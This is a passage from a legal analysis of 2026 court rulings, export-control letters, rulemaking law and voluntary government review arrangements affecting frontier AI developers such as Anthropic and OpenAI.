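In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026), Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. He relied more than Lin had on the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also gave more weight to a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over whether its terms allowed the use of Claude in an ongoing operation abroad. Katsas rejected the due process claim because the department had promptly told Anthropic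 about the exclusion and its reasons, then given the company a fair chance to contest it.

*Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (Reason, 2026) reprints the panel's reasoning on retaliation. Katsas agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion was a serious penalty, but saw "no causal connection between the two". The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million despite years of such advocacy, in July 2025. It kept negotiating after Amodei published a long article on AI weapons in January 2026, and acted only when the talks over the contract term collapsed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the speech claim.

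Katsas's account of the timing is persuasive for a decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems, but much less so for the measures Lin reviewed. A failed military contract does not explain a ban across the civilian government or a boycott by private companies.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind. The court had not acted on the petition by 20 November. That day, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take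 the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Nobody appears to have reported an appeal from her August judgment. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain under § 4713, while Lin's judgment sets aside the designation under § 3252 and bars agencies from carrying out the wider ban.

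### What Anthropic would have to prove about the June letter

The government would first respond to a due process claim by arguing that Anthropic had lost nothing it was entitled to. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), a case about imported tea, that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic would also find stigma-plus harder to show than in the Pentagon case. Lutnick's letter was private, and although it described a risk that foreign spies would obtain the models, it did not call Anthropic an adversary.

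*Ralls* offers a better argument. The company won because it already owned the wind farms when the government intervened. Anthropic already had contracts with paying customers, and contract rights are a form of property. It could argue that the letter took away existing business, while a rule against future sales would only have limited its opportunities. Lin did not need to decide whether Anthropic's government contracts were protected property, so her order did not test this argument.

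Urgency would be the government's strongest argument. The Pentagon had months to talk to Anthropic and controlled its own computers, but in June, Fable 5 was already public, and officials believed that foreign military hackers could get around its safeguards. A week's notice would have given those hackers another week to do so. The government could also say that it warned Anthropic by telephone before the letter arrived and met the company's staff the following Monday. Under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, a prompt explanation afterwards may be enough.

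To answer this, Anthropic would have to show that a short delay would have made little difference. It could point to the Commerce Department's reported approval of the launch and to its own tests of rival models. It could also cite the National Security Agency's reported push for emergency controls before the launch, because officials already considering controls had time to raise their concerns.

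A judge would probably still accept that officials could act on 12 June before explaining why. The government would have more trouble defending its silence about the unclassified evidence over the next two weeks, even if an emergency justified the initial restriction. Katsas stressed that the Pentagon had given Anthropic its reasons, whereas Anthropic says that the June letter gave no specifics. Applying for a licence would not have solved this, because applicants have no right to see why BIS found a risk.

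Retaliation would be harder to prove than in the Pentagon case. Anthropic could again rely on its public advocacy, and could add its lawsuit against the Pentagon, since the First Amendment also protects the right to go to court. It could cite Hegseth's comment linking the export controls to the earlier fight, and the Commerce Department's decision not to restrict OpenAI's models. The department was also a defendant before Lin, who held it liable on both constitutional claims because its offices had begun removing Anthropic's products in March.

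But Hegseth did not write the export letter, and obeying a presidential order in March is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives in June. Lutnick's letter contained no insults. Lin herself distinguished a 2026 Ninth Circuit case in which unions challenged an executive order. Hostile remarks in the talking points issued with that order did not prove retaliation, because the order itself contained no hostile language and had a legitimate national security basis. Lutnick's letter looks more like that order than like Hegseth's post. It also came a day or two after Amazon's discovery, and the department lifted the restriction after Anthropic improved its safeguards.

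The government could also use Katsas's reasoning. He attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, and government lawyers could attribute the June letter to the company's refusal to pull Fable when asked. Refusing to switch off a product is conduct rather than speech, even if the company also criticises the request. Anthropic would need emails or testimony showing that its politics had influenced the decision, or that officials had treated a less outspoken company with a similar model more leniently.

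A constitutional claim might help a firm get that evidence. When Lin considered such claims, she looked at sworn statements from outside the official record and noted that courts in her circuit often allow discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. In an export case, the government would resist by citing classified information, and a judge might read some of the material in private. But without a constitutional claim, a challenger might never see a document like Michael's memorandum.

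The two claims also lead to different remedies. If Anthropic proved retaliation, a court could order the department to stop enforcing the letter. Winning on due process might achieve much less. In *Hesai* and both terrorism-list cases, the D.C. Circuit found the procedures inadequate but left the designations in place while officials repeated the process. Lin cancelled the Pentagon's designation because it also violated the statute, but ECRA makes that ground very hard to use. A company could therefore win a due process claim against such a letter and still need a licence.

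## When must an agency publish a rule instead of sending letters or guidance?

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), an agency normally has to propose a rule and take public comments before it creates a new legal duty for a whole class of people. It can issue an order to a single company without doing so, and it can explain its views in guidance as long as the guidance does not bind anyone in practice. But the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export controls from these APA limits, so the Commerce Department had no general duty to publish a rule before it restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

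The limits still apply to controls that officials issue under other laws. ECRA also leaves in place an agency's separate duty, under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, to send a new rule to Congress before the rule takes effect. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates the government for Congress, concluded that this duty covered a Commerce Department press release about AI. The department had never sent the press release to Congress, and the finding did not make it change its policy.

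### Choosing between a rule and an order

The APA divides most agency decisions into rules and orders. A rule sets policy for the future, usually for everyone in a certain position. An order settles a particular matter, such as whether a company may have a licence, and the agency does not have to consult the public first. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) explains that courts look past a document's label and ask whether the agency was setting general policy or applying the law to particular facts, and whether the decision immediately affected identified parties.

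An agency that can both make general rules and decide individual cases can usually choose which to use. The leading case is the second *Chenery* decision, from 1947. While a utility holding company was reorganising, its managers bought preferred shares that would have given them more than 10% of the new company's common stock. No rule forbade this and nobody had proved fraud, but the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let the managers convert the shares and made them give up the shares at cost plus interest. The managers argued that the commission could ban such profits only through a general rule for future cases. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the choice lies "primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency".

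In *Chenery*, the Court wanted agencies to make policy through rules as much as possible. But it accepted that an agency may not have foreseen a problem, may know too little about it to write a general rule, or may face cases too varied for one rule to cover. Government lawyers could make all three arguments about frontier models. The claim that nobody foresaw the problem would be the weakest, because the department had already written a general rule on model weights in January 2025. Still, *Chenery* doesn't require an agency to prove that a rule was impractical.

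In *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same principle to a change of policy. The labour board had decided that a company's buyers could join a union, although its earlier decisions suggested otherwise. An appeals court told the board to make a rule instead. The justices reversed on that point, partly because buyers' duties varied so much between companies that a general standard would have been little use. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, said that this freedom to choose was widely accepted by 1991, although most major agencies had come to prefer rules.

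The Court left some limits in *Bell Aerospace*, pointing out that the board was not imposing fines, or new liability on people who had relied on its earlier statements. A developer could cite that passage if the department tried to penalise it for having served foreign customers in reliance on BIS's 2014 cloud opinion. The passage would be less useful against the June letter, which applied only from the day it arrived.

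An agency also can't disguise a general rule as an order. In *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon* (1969), six justices objected that the labour board had announced a new duty for employers in an earlier case without applying it to the companies in that case. The duty therefore worked only as a rule for everyone else. The Ninth Circuit went further in *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), holding that an agency must make a rule to change the law for a whole industry, but other courts have seldom followed it. These cases would matter if Commerce wrote to one developer and then treated the letter as the standard for all developers.

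### Guidance that binds in practice

The APA exempts two kinds of guidance from public comment. An interpretive rule explains what an existing law already requires, while a policy statement describes how an agency plans to use its discretion. Neither has the force of law. An agency can abuse the exemption by calling a document guidance and then treating everyone who departs from it as a lawbreaker.

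In *Appalachian Power v. EPA* (2000), power companies challenged Environmental Protection Agency guidance on how often plants should monitor their air pollution. The published rules called for periodic monitoring, and the guidance directed state permit officials to consider demanding more than existing standards required. A closing paragraph described the document as guidance only, but the D.C. Circuit dismissed that as boilerplate. It reasoned that guidance is binding in practice if an agency treats it as controlling, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies to believe they will lose their permits unless they comply. The court set the whole document aside because the agency had in effect changed its rules without public comment.

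In *CropLife*, a case about pesticide studies on people that Judge Lin cited in the Pentagon dispute, the D.C. Circuit struck down a policy that the Environmental Protection Agency had announced in a press release. The agency had previously considered such studies case by case, but the new policy left officials no room to make exceptions while scientists reviewed the ethics. Because the policy removed that discretion, the court held that the agency should have sought public comment first, and it restored the old practice.

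The same court has sometimes been stricter about which guidance it will review. In *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014), it refused to review a document on coal-mining permits that the agency had titled "Final Guidance", because companies and state officials could legally ignore it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defining Final Agency Action for APA and CRA Review* (2026) describes two lines of cases. In one, judges look for a legal consequence, while in the other they consider a document's practical effect, including informal pressure to conform.

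Suppose an agency acting outside the export laws published safety scores that a model "should" reach before release. A developer free to ignore the scores might be unable to sue under *National Mining*, but it would have a good case under *Appalachian Power* if officials were refusing to approve models that fell short. Neither decision would help the developer if BIS published the same scores under ECRA.

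### The military and foreign affairs exemption

Even where the rest of the APA applies, an agency can skip public comment to the extent that a rule involves "a military or foreign affairs function of the United States". A public debate about how to respond to another country could reveal the government's plans or damage negotiations.

Courts have kept the foreign affairs exemption fairly narrow, since almost any rule about trade or immigration affects foreigners somehow. The Second and Ninth Circuits have asked whether taking comments would have "definitely undesirable international consequences". In *CAIR Coalition v. Trump* (2020), a judge in Washington, D.C. held that a rule must clearly and directly involve foreign affairs to qualify. He rejected the government's argument that an asylum rule qualified because of its connection to talks with other countries.

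Secretary of State Marco Rubio took a much broader view in a determination published in March 2025. He declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function under the APA. Government lawyers would cite the determination to defend almost any control on foreign use of a model. But after *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what the exemption means.

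BIS routinely cited the exemption before ECRA, when export controls were based on IEEPA, but needs it less now. The exemption would matter more if another agency restricted AI under a different law. A rule against giving a model to foreign armed forces would probably qualify, but a requirement that every developer test its models before selling them to Americans would be much harder to fit within the exemption.

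The exemption also has a narrower effect than ECRA's. It removes the comment period, but a company can still ask a court to decide whether the agency exceeded its powers or failed to explain its decision.

### What researchers have found about guidance

An agency can often pursue the same aim through a rule, an individual order, a lawsuit or guidance, each with its own procedure, legal force and degree of court review. Judges normally expect agencies to give reasons for important decisions, but Elizabeth Magill's *Agency Choice of Policymaking Form* (2004) used case law to show that judges don't ask why an agency chose one form over another. So even under the APA, a court would probably not have made Lutnick explain why he sent a letter instead of issuing an emergency regulation.

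Robert Anthony studied documents from many agencies for ACUS and found officials treating supposedly non-binding papers as settled law. In *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, Guidances, Manuals, and the Like* (1992), he argued that an agency should use a legislative rule whenever it wants to bind the public, formally or in practice, unless it is only interpreting an existing duty. Otherwise, companies have to obey a policy they had no chance to comment on and may be unable to challenge in court.

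Anthony's examples show that the abuse happens, but not how common it is. Connor Raso (2010) tried to measure this in *Strategic or Sincere?*, using data on the guidance and rules that agencies had issued. He tested whether agencies turned to guidance when formal rulemaking would have been harder, and found little evidence that they often used it to avoid the rulemaking process. His data depended heavily on what agencies had disclosed and classed as significant guidance, so a private letter to one company would not have shown up.

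For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people from agencies, companies and advocacy groups to find out why firms follow guidance they can legally ignore. The pressure was strongest on companies that need an agency's approval before they can act, and on those that want to keep the goodwill of officials they deal with year after year. Firms also followed guidance because they feared heavy penalties and because they had compliance staff, whose job is to take official statements seriously.

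Parrillo found that officials were often inflexible for ordinary reasons. Considering an exception takes time, and granting one can look like favouritism or prompt demands from other companies. He therefore doubted that bad faith explained most of the problem.

Anthony and Parrillo agree that guidance can bind companies in practice, but disagree about the remedy. Anthony wanted agencies to go through rulemaking before they bind anyone. Parrillo worried about the burden of rulemaking and preferred to make agencies more willing to consider exceptions and explain their decisions. Raso's findings also count against a broad new requirement, since it would fall on many agencies that were not using guidance to evade rulemaking.

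Parrillo's explanation fits frontier developers best. They may need export licences, expect to release a new model every few months, and could face criminal charges for a mistake. His interviews suggest that such companies would follow even a mild suggestion from BIS. But his remedy depends on officials listening to requests for exceptions and explaining their answers, and a company can do little to make BIS do either because ECRA bars ordinary court review. Anthony's remedy would at least have made the evidence about rival models public before a general control took effect.

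### The press release of May 2025

Two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce it. The department had not yet taken the formal steps to repeal the rule, so it stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether the Commerce Department should have submitted its press release to Congress. GAO answered on 12 May 2026. Its *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) treats the press release as two decisions, a plan to repeal the rule and a policy of not enforcing it in the meantime.

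The plan did not have to go to Congress yet because Commerce had only announced it and still had to carry out a rulemaking. The department's own wording was uncertain, as it "announced" a rescission on its website but "initiated" one in the PDF version.

The non-enforcement policy differed because it took effect at once and no further step was pending. The Congressional Review Act uses the APA's definition of a rule, which covers an agency's statement of future policy even if it is not legally binding. GAO found that the policy met each part of the definition because it came from an agency using its own statutory powers, applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered, and changed how the department would act from then on.

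Commerce replied that the press release was not final, citing a D.C. Circuit test for when a company can sue. GAO considered that test irrelevant because the Review Act concerns what Congress gets to examine. GAO had reasoned the same way in earlier decisions. Draft guidance that an agency planned to revise after public comment did not have to go to Congress, but Commerce had named no process that might lead it to revise its order to enforcement staff.

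The Review Act has three exceptions. The first covers rules of particular applicability, meaning those aimed at identified parties, but the press release applied to the whole industry. The second covers agency management and personnel, which did not fit a policy meant to give companies relief. The department's best argument relied on the third, which covers internal procedures that do not substantially affect outsiders' rights or obligations. It said it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

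GAO's own decisions gave this some support. In 2018, GAO decided that the Justice Department did not need to submit its "zero-tolerance" policy of prosecuting people who entered the country illegally, since illegal entry was already a crime. In 2024, it reached the same conclusion about a 12-month period in which the Education Department shielded student-loan borrowers from the worst consequences of missed payments.

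The loan decision is harder to distinguish, because it also involved a general promise not to impose the usual penalties. But borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accruing, and the promise had an end date. Commerce, by contrast, was acting as though the Diffusion Rule no longer existed. Companies could skip its licences and checks, and nobody could use the licence exceptions it had created. The department had also told GAO that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which made it difficult to describe the policy as a purely internal matter.

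GAO found a closer match in a January 2026 decision. The agency that supervises credit unions had used a press statement to end a requirement that some of them report overdraft fee income. GAO treated that as a rule because it encouraged credit unions to change how they did business. GAO concluded that Commerce's non-enforcement policy was also a rule, which the department should have submitted to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it took effect.

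Commerce apparently did not argue that ECRA's exemption from the APA also exempts it from the Review Act, and that argument would have been weak. The exemption does not mention the Review Act. It covers the APA section that defines a rule, so government lawyers could argue that nothing done under ECRA meets the definition. But the Review Act only borrows that section's wording, and BIS has itself submitted rules to Congress, including its one-year suspension of expanded controls on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The U.S. Senate's *119 SJ 112 PCS* (2026), a resolution to disapprove that suspension, was on the Senate calendar by the end of April 2026.

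### Why a letter to one company is different

Under GAO's reasoning, the June letter probably did not have to go to Congress. The Review Act does not cover orders, and it exempts rules of particular applicability. GAO's *U.S. Department of the Interior* (2024) concerns a similar document, a memorandum cancelling seven Arctic oil leases held by an Alaskan public body. GAO classified the cancellation as an order because the leases were a form of licence. It added that the memorandum would be exempt even if it were a rule, because it addressed what one identified body could do and rested on facts specific to that body.

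The comparison is inexact because Lutnick was imposing a new licence requirement and Anthropic had no licence for him to cancel. A government lawyer might therefore prefer the exemption for rules of particular applicability. Lutnick addressed one company, named two of its models and restricted what it could do with them. The sponsors of the Review Act also listed export licences among their examples of such rules, though only after Congress had passed it.

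GAO's *U.S. Department of Justice* decision of 24 November 2026 gives the government more recent support. GAO found that the Review Act did not cover an order releasing named plaintiffs from tax claims. The order dealt with a particular set of facts and took effect on those plaintiffs immediately.

Lutnick's June letter was addressed to an identified party and imposed legal duties on nobody else. Anthropic's customers could still argue that it was generally applicable because it affected hundreds of millions of people. GAO once found that a plan for the flow of a single river was generally applicable because of its effects across several watersheds, but that plan was not addressed to an identified party.

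The department would have a weaker case if it wrote to several developers at once. The Congressional Research Service describes a 2019 decision in which GAO refused to exempt a letter to eight named bank holding companies because it set out general expectations without considering each company's circumstances. A table from the Office of Senator Schiff's *GAO CRA Opinions and Related Action on Joint Resolutions of Disapproval* (2025) lists another example, a 2007 letter to state health officials about children's insurance. GAO's *Federal Communications Commission* (2026) reaches the same result for a document the commission had called an order. If Commerce sent every frontier developer a letter with the same conditions, GAO might well call it a rule.

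Under the Review Act, Commerce should have told Congress when it relaxed a control for a whole industry, but probably did not have to when it shut off a widely used product. These outcomes are hard to reconcile with the act's purpose. The act covers general policy, so an agency can avoid it by restricting one company at a time.

### Why the decision changed so little

GAO cannot cancel an agency's policy or punish an agency for ignoring the law. The Review Act also bars courts from reviewing any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts, including the D.C. Circuit, have read this to bar lawsuits over an agency's failure to submit a rule, although two district courts have disagreed.

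A GAO decision can let Congress vote on the policy. Warren had the text printed in the Congressional Record (2026) on 18 May, which Congress accepts in place of the agency's own submission. Senators can then use a fast-track procedure to disapprove the policy. Thirty of them can force a resolution out of committee, debate is limited to 10 hours, and a simple majority can pass it. If the resolution becomes law, the policy is treated as never having taken effect, and the agency may not adopt substantially the same one without new legislation.

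But a resolution needs the President's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Without those votes, President Trump would have had to approve a resolution against his own administration's policy. Even if it had become law, the resolution would not have forced Commerce to bring any cases under the Diffusion Rule.

GAO's findings matter much more when Congress and the President both want to undo a previous administration's work. In 2018, Congress used a GAO finding to overturn a five-year-old bulletin on car loans, the first time it had disapproved guidance this way. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists several Biden-era plans for public land that were overturned the same way. The Senate had strengthened the practice in May 2025 by voting 51 to 46 that actions GAO had found to be rules qualify for the fast track, according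 to Legilist.

Congress can also use the Congressional Review Act when GAO disagrees that it applies. The Environmental Protection Agency had submitted three waivers for state pollution standards as rules. In March 2025, GAO repeated its view that such waivers are orders, and would be exempt even if they were rules, according to a text in the Congressional Record (2025). Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) notes that Congress then used the act despite GAO's opinion. By that precedent, a President who wanted to undo a predecessor's letter to one company could try the same method, but it would be easier to withdraw the letter himself.

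The decision mainly added doubt for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in force, that BIS still was not enforcing it, and that the government has five years to bring a case under ECRA. A company that had exported without a required licence would argue that it had relied on the department's announcement. That is a strong argument for leniency, but a press release the department never submitted protects the company less than a repeal would.

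The uncertainty lasted for months. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter complaining that the promised replacement still had not appeared. According to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), BIS has since formally repealed the rule. So when Lutnick sent the June letter, the department still had a published licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, but had told companies it would not enforce it.

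### Four instruments compared

The table assumes that the Commerce Department uses each instrument under ECRA. If an agency acted under another law, a press release or guidance that bound companies in practice might need public comment, and a court could review it under the APA.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Is public comment required? | Must Congress be told? | Can a court review it under ECRA? |
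|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to one firm | The firm that receives it | No, although the emerging-technology power requires comment when agencies identify the technology | Probably not under the Congressional Review Act; ECRA requires periodic reports on use of the emerging-technology power | No APA review; constitutional and ultra vires claims, or a defence in a penalty case |
| Press release announcing a general policy | No company by itself, though it may direct the department's own staff | No | Yes, if the policy is final and no exception applies | No APA review; constitutional and ultra vires claims only |
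| Published guidance | Nobody by itself, though firms often follow it | No | Usually, if it is final, general and adds something new | No APA review; a court may consider the department's reading of the law in a penalty case |
| Private request to one firm | Nobody | No | Probably not | No APA review; a constitutional claim is possible if officials use threats |

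## Is a voluntary release arrangement open to challenge?

A voluntary arrangement for releasing AI models is open to challenge in principle, because courts can treat an official's request as an order if the official backs it with a threat. But somebody has to sue and prove the threat. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days in June and July 2026 at the government's request, and nobody appears to have sued.

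### The order of 2 June

President Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under section 3(b), a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

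The order's 30-day period comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe it as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so the whole process could delay a public launch by much more than 30 days.

The order leaves the definition of a covered model to a classified testing process. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered, and Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body. A developer can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered.

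Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, so the letter Anthropic received ten days later did not breach the order. Section 5 also rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court, so a developer can't sue to hold the government to section 3(c).

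A suit against the order itself would probably fail too, because the order instructs only officials. In August 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed several states' challenge to directives on postal voting, according to CyberScoop's *SCOTUS tosses one of two injunctions against Trump USPS mail-in ballot rules* (2026). The justices ruled 6–3 that the states lacked standing because the disputed sections required nothing of anyone outside the executive branch.

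### OpenAI's limited release

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview the next day, with around 20 organisations according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

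It isn't clear how much control officials had over the list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean only that the company sent officials the names. But TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff the administration would approve customers case by case, which is much closer to licensing.

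In the same announcement, OpenAI objected mildly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the best way to reach a wider release within weeks.

The White House cleared the launch of GPT-5.6 after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. It had followed an improvised procedure because the framework did not exist yet. It had agreed to that procedure two weeks after the government shut down its main competitor's newest models.

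### What the government agreed and published afterwards

Some companies were already sharing models. On 5 May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced voluntary agreements with several developers for access to their models before release, according to EY. On 14 July, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the order had called for, to coordinate the repair of software flaws. A week later, Google said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

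Officials finished the framework by the August deadline but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that they went through it in Washington on 4 August with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. McGuire, the former White House official, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen groups from the left and right later asked for its release.

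The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes a White House official who reportedly accepted that the framework was unclassified but said this did not mean officials would "broadcast" it to everyone.

On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of them. One record is the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 are messages to AI companies, written between 25 June and 17 September, that identify partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the framework's legal authority, and it is withholding that draft too.

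Among other grounds, the government withheld the framework under the exemption for national security secrets, which applies only to properly classified information. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless somebody classified the document later. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal.

The administration has been more open about a separate pact. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump. It relies on independent audits and companies' internal controls. The headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* suggests that the pact has little legal force.

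### When a request becomes an order

The Supreme Court's leading case on official pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what he had done about the list, and the distributor withdrew the books. The commission had no power to punish anyone, and the state argued that it only gave advice. The Court held that the commission had set up a system of censorship, since people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution.

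In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to drop it. The NRA said she told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook other violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case proceed. A plaintiff must show that the official's conduct, viewed in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts can consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the words referred to bad consequences. Although the insurers had broken the law, Vullo could not use even a valid enforcement power to suppress the NRA's speech.

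Officials may still try to persuade. They can criticise a company, explain what the law requires and ask for help.

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing to sue, without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. Each plaintiff had to connect a particular restriction to government pressure and show that it was likely to happen again. They could not do this because the platforms had begun removing similar posts for their own reasons.

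### Kessler's remark about tools

At the House hearing in July, Rep. Ami Bera asked whether the government had the authority to compel the next frontier laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order, according to S&P Global.

Most of the considerations in *Vullo* suggest a threat. Kessler runs the bureau that would issue an informed letter, and he mentioned a specific consequence that his department had imposed on Anthropic a month earlier. The law firm HSF Kramer had already advised clients that the possibility of sudden export controls "places significant risk around nonparticipation".

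As S&P Global summarised the exchange, Kessler linked the tools to whether a company joined a process that the order calls voluntary. The link appears only in the reporter's paraphrase, so a judge would want to read the transcript. The government could reply that Kessler was calmly answering a lawmaker in public. He named no company, asked for nothing specific and described a power he believed he had. This would be a good answer if he had instead said that the bureau would act whenever a model posed a serious risk.

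These decisions protect speech, so even after proving a clear threat, a developer would have to show that restricting a model's release suppresses the developer's expression. Courts have not decided whether a model's answers count as expression. The claim would be easier to make if officials used the tools against a company because it had criticised the framework, since that would be ordinary retaliation.

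A developer could also argue that no statute lets officials delay a release to Americans. ECRA's bar on APA claims might be less of an obstacle here than in a challenge to an informed letter, because the two offices that approached OpenAI do not run export controls. If they were acting only under the President's order, the bar would not protect them. The developer would still have to persuade a judge that a request it could legally refuse was a final decision, and that a White House office is an agency under the APA. On finality, Judge Lin's attention to practical effects in the Pentagon case would help the developer, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling on coal-mining guidance would weaken its argument.

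Kessler's remark can't show that officials coerced OpenAI, because he made it after GPT-5.6 was public. OpenAI would have to rely on the example of Anthropic and on whatever officials told it privately. No public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI.

### Why so few of these cases reach a court

The company under pressure usually has the best legal claim but the least reason to sue. OpenAI got its wider release in 13 days, sooner than it could have expected a court to decide a contested case. It will also need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Because it publicly called the preview its best option, it would have trouble arguing later that it had no choice. HSF Kramer concluded from Anthropic's experience that negotiation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit.

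The Court dealt with a similar problem in *Bantam Books*. The distributor did not sue, but four publishers did, and the Court let them sue because the commission had targeted their books. It recognised that a distributor who loses a few titles may not think a lawsuit is worthwhile. An AI customer is in a weaker position than those publishers, because officials who limit a model's release aren't trying to suppress anything the customer wrote.

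Customers would then have to show standing under *Murthy*. They could quote OpenAI's statement that it limited the preview at the government's request, which is better evidence that the government caused the restriction than the social media users had in that case. The government would reply that, in the same announcement, OpenAI also attributed its "phased release" to the model's abilities and uncertainty about misuse. If OpenAI would have limited the preview without the request, the request did not harm the customer. The customer would also need to show that another delay was likely, because an injunction is no use once a model is on sale. Damages are very unlikely, since the Supreme Court refused in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) to let people sue federal officers for money over First Amendment retaliation.

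Outsiders sometimes win when they can get the correspondence between officials and companies. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard asking them to stop handling payments for Backpage, a website that carried sex advertisements. Both companies complied. Visa later denied that it had felt threatened, but the Seventh Circuit ruled for Backpage, relying on Dart's letter and emails between his staff and the card companies.

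An AI customer would probably start with much less. Protect Democracy argued in its complaint, "Courts cannot review action they cannot identify." The 28 withheld messages show that officials did put some decisions in writing, but the public can't read them. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement supporting that lawsuit, Legion's chief executive said he had filed several information requests about the June controls. The first agency to respond took 58 days to refuse to speed up his request. Rothrock also disclosed that Legion had voluntarily dropped its case against the June letter once its access to Fable 5 came back, so even the one known challenge to a binding control ended without a ruling.

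### Arm-twisting and agency threats

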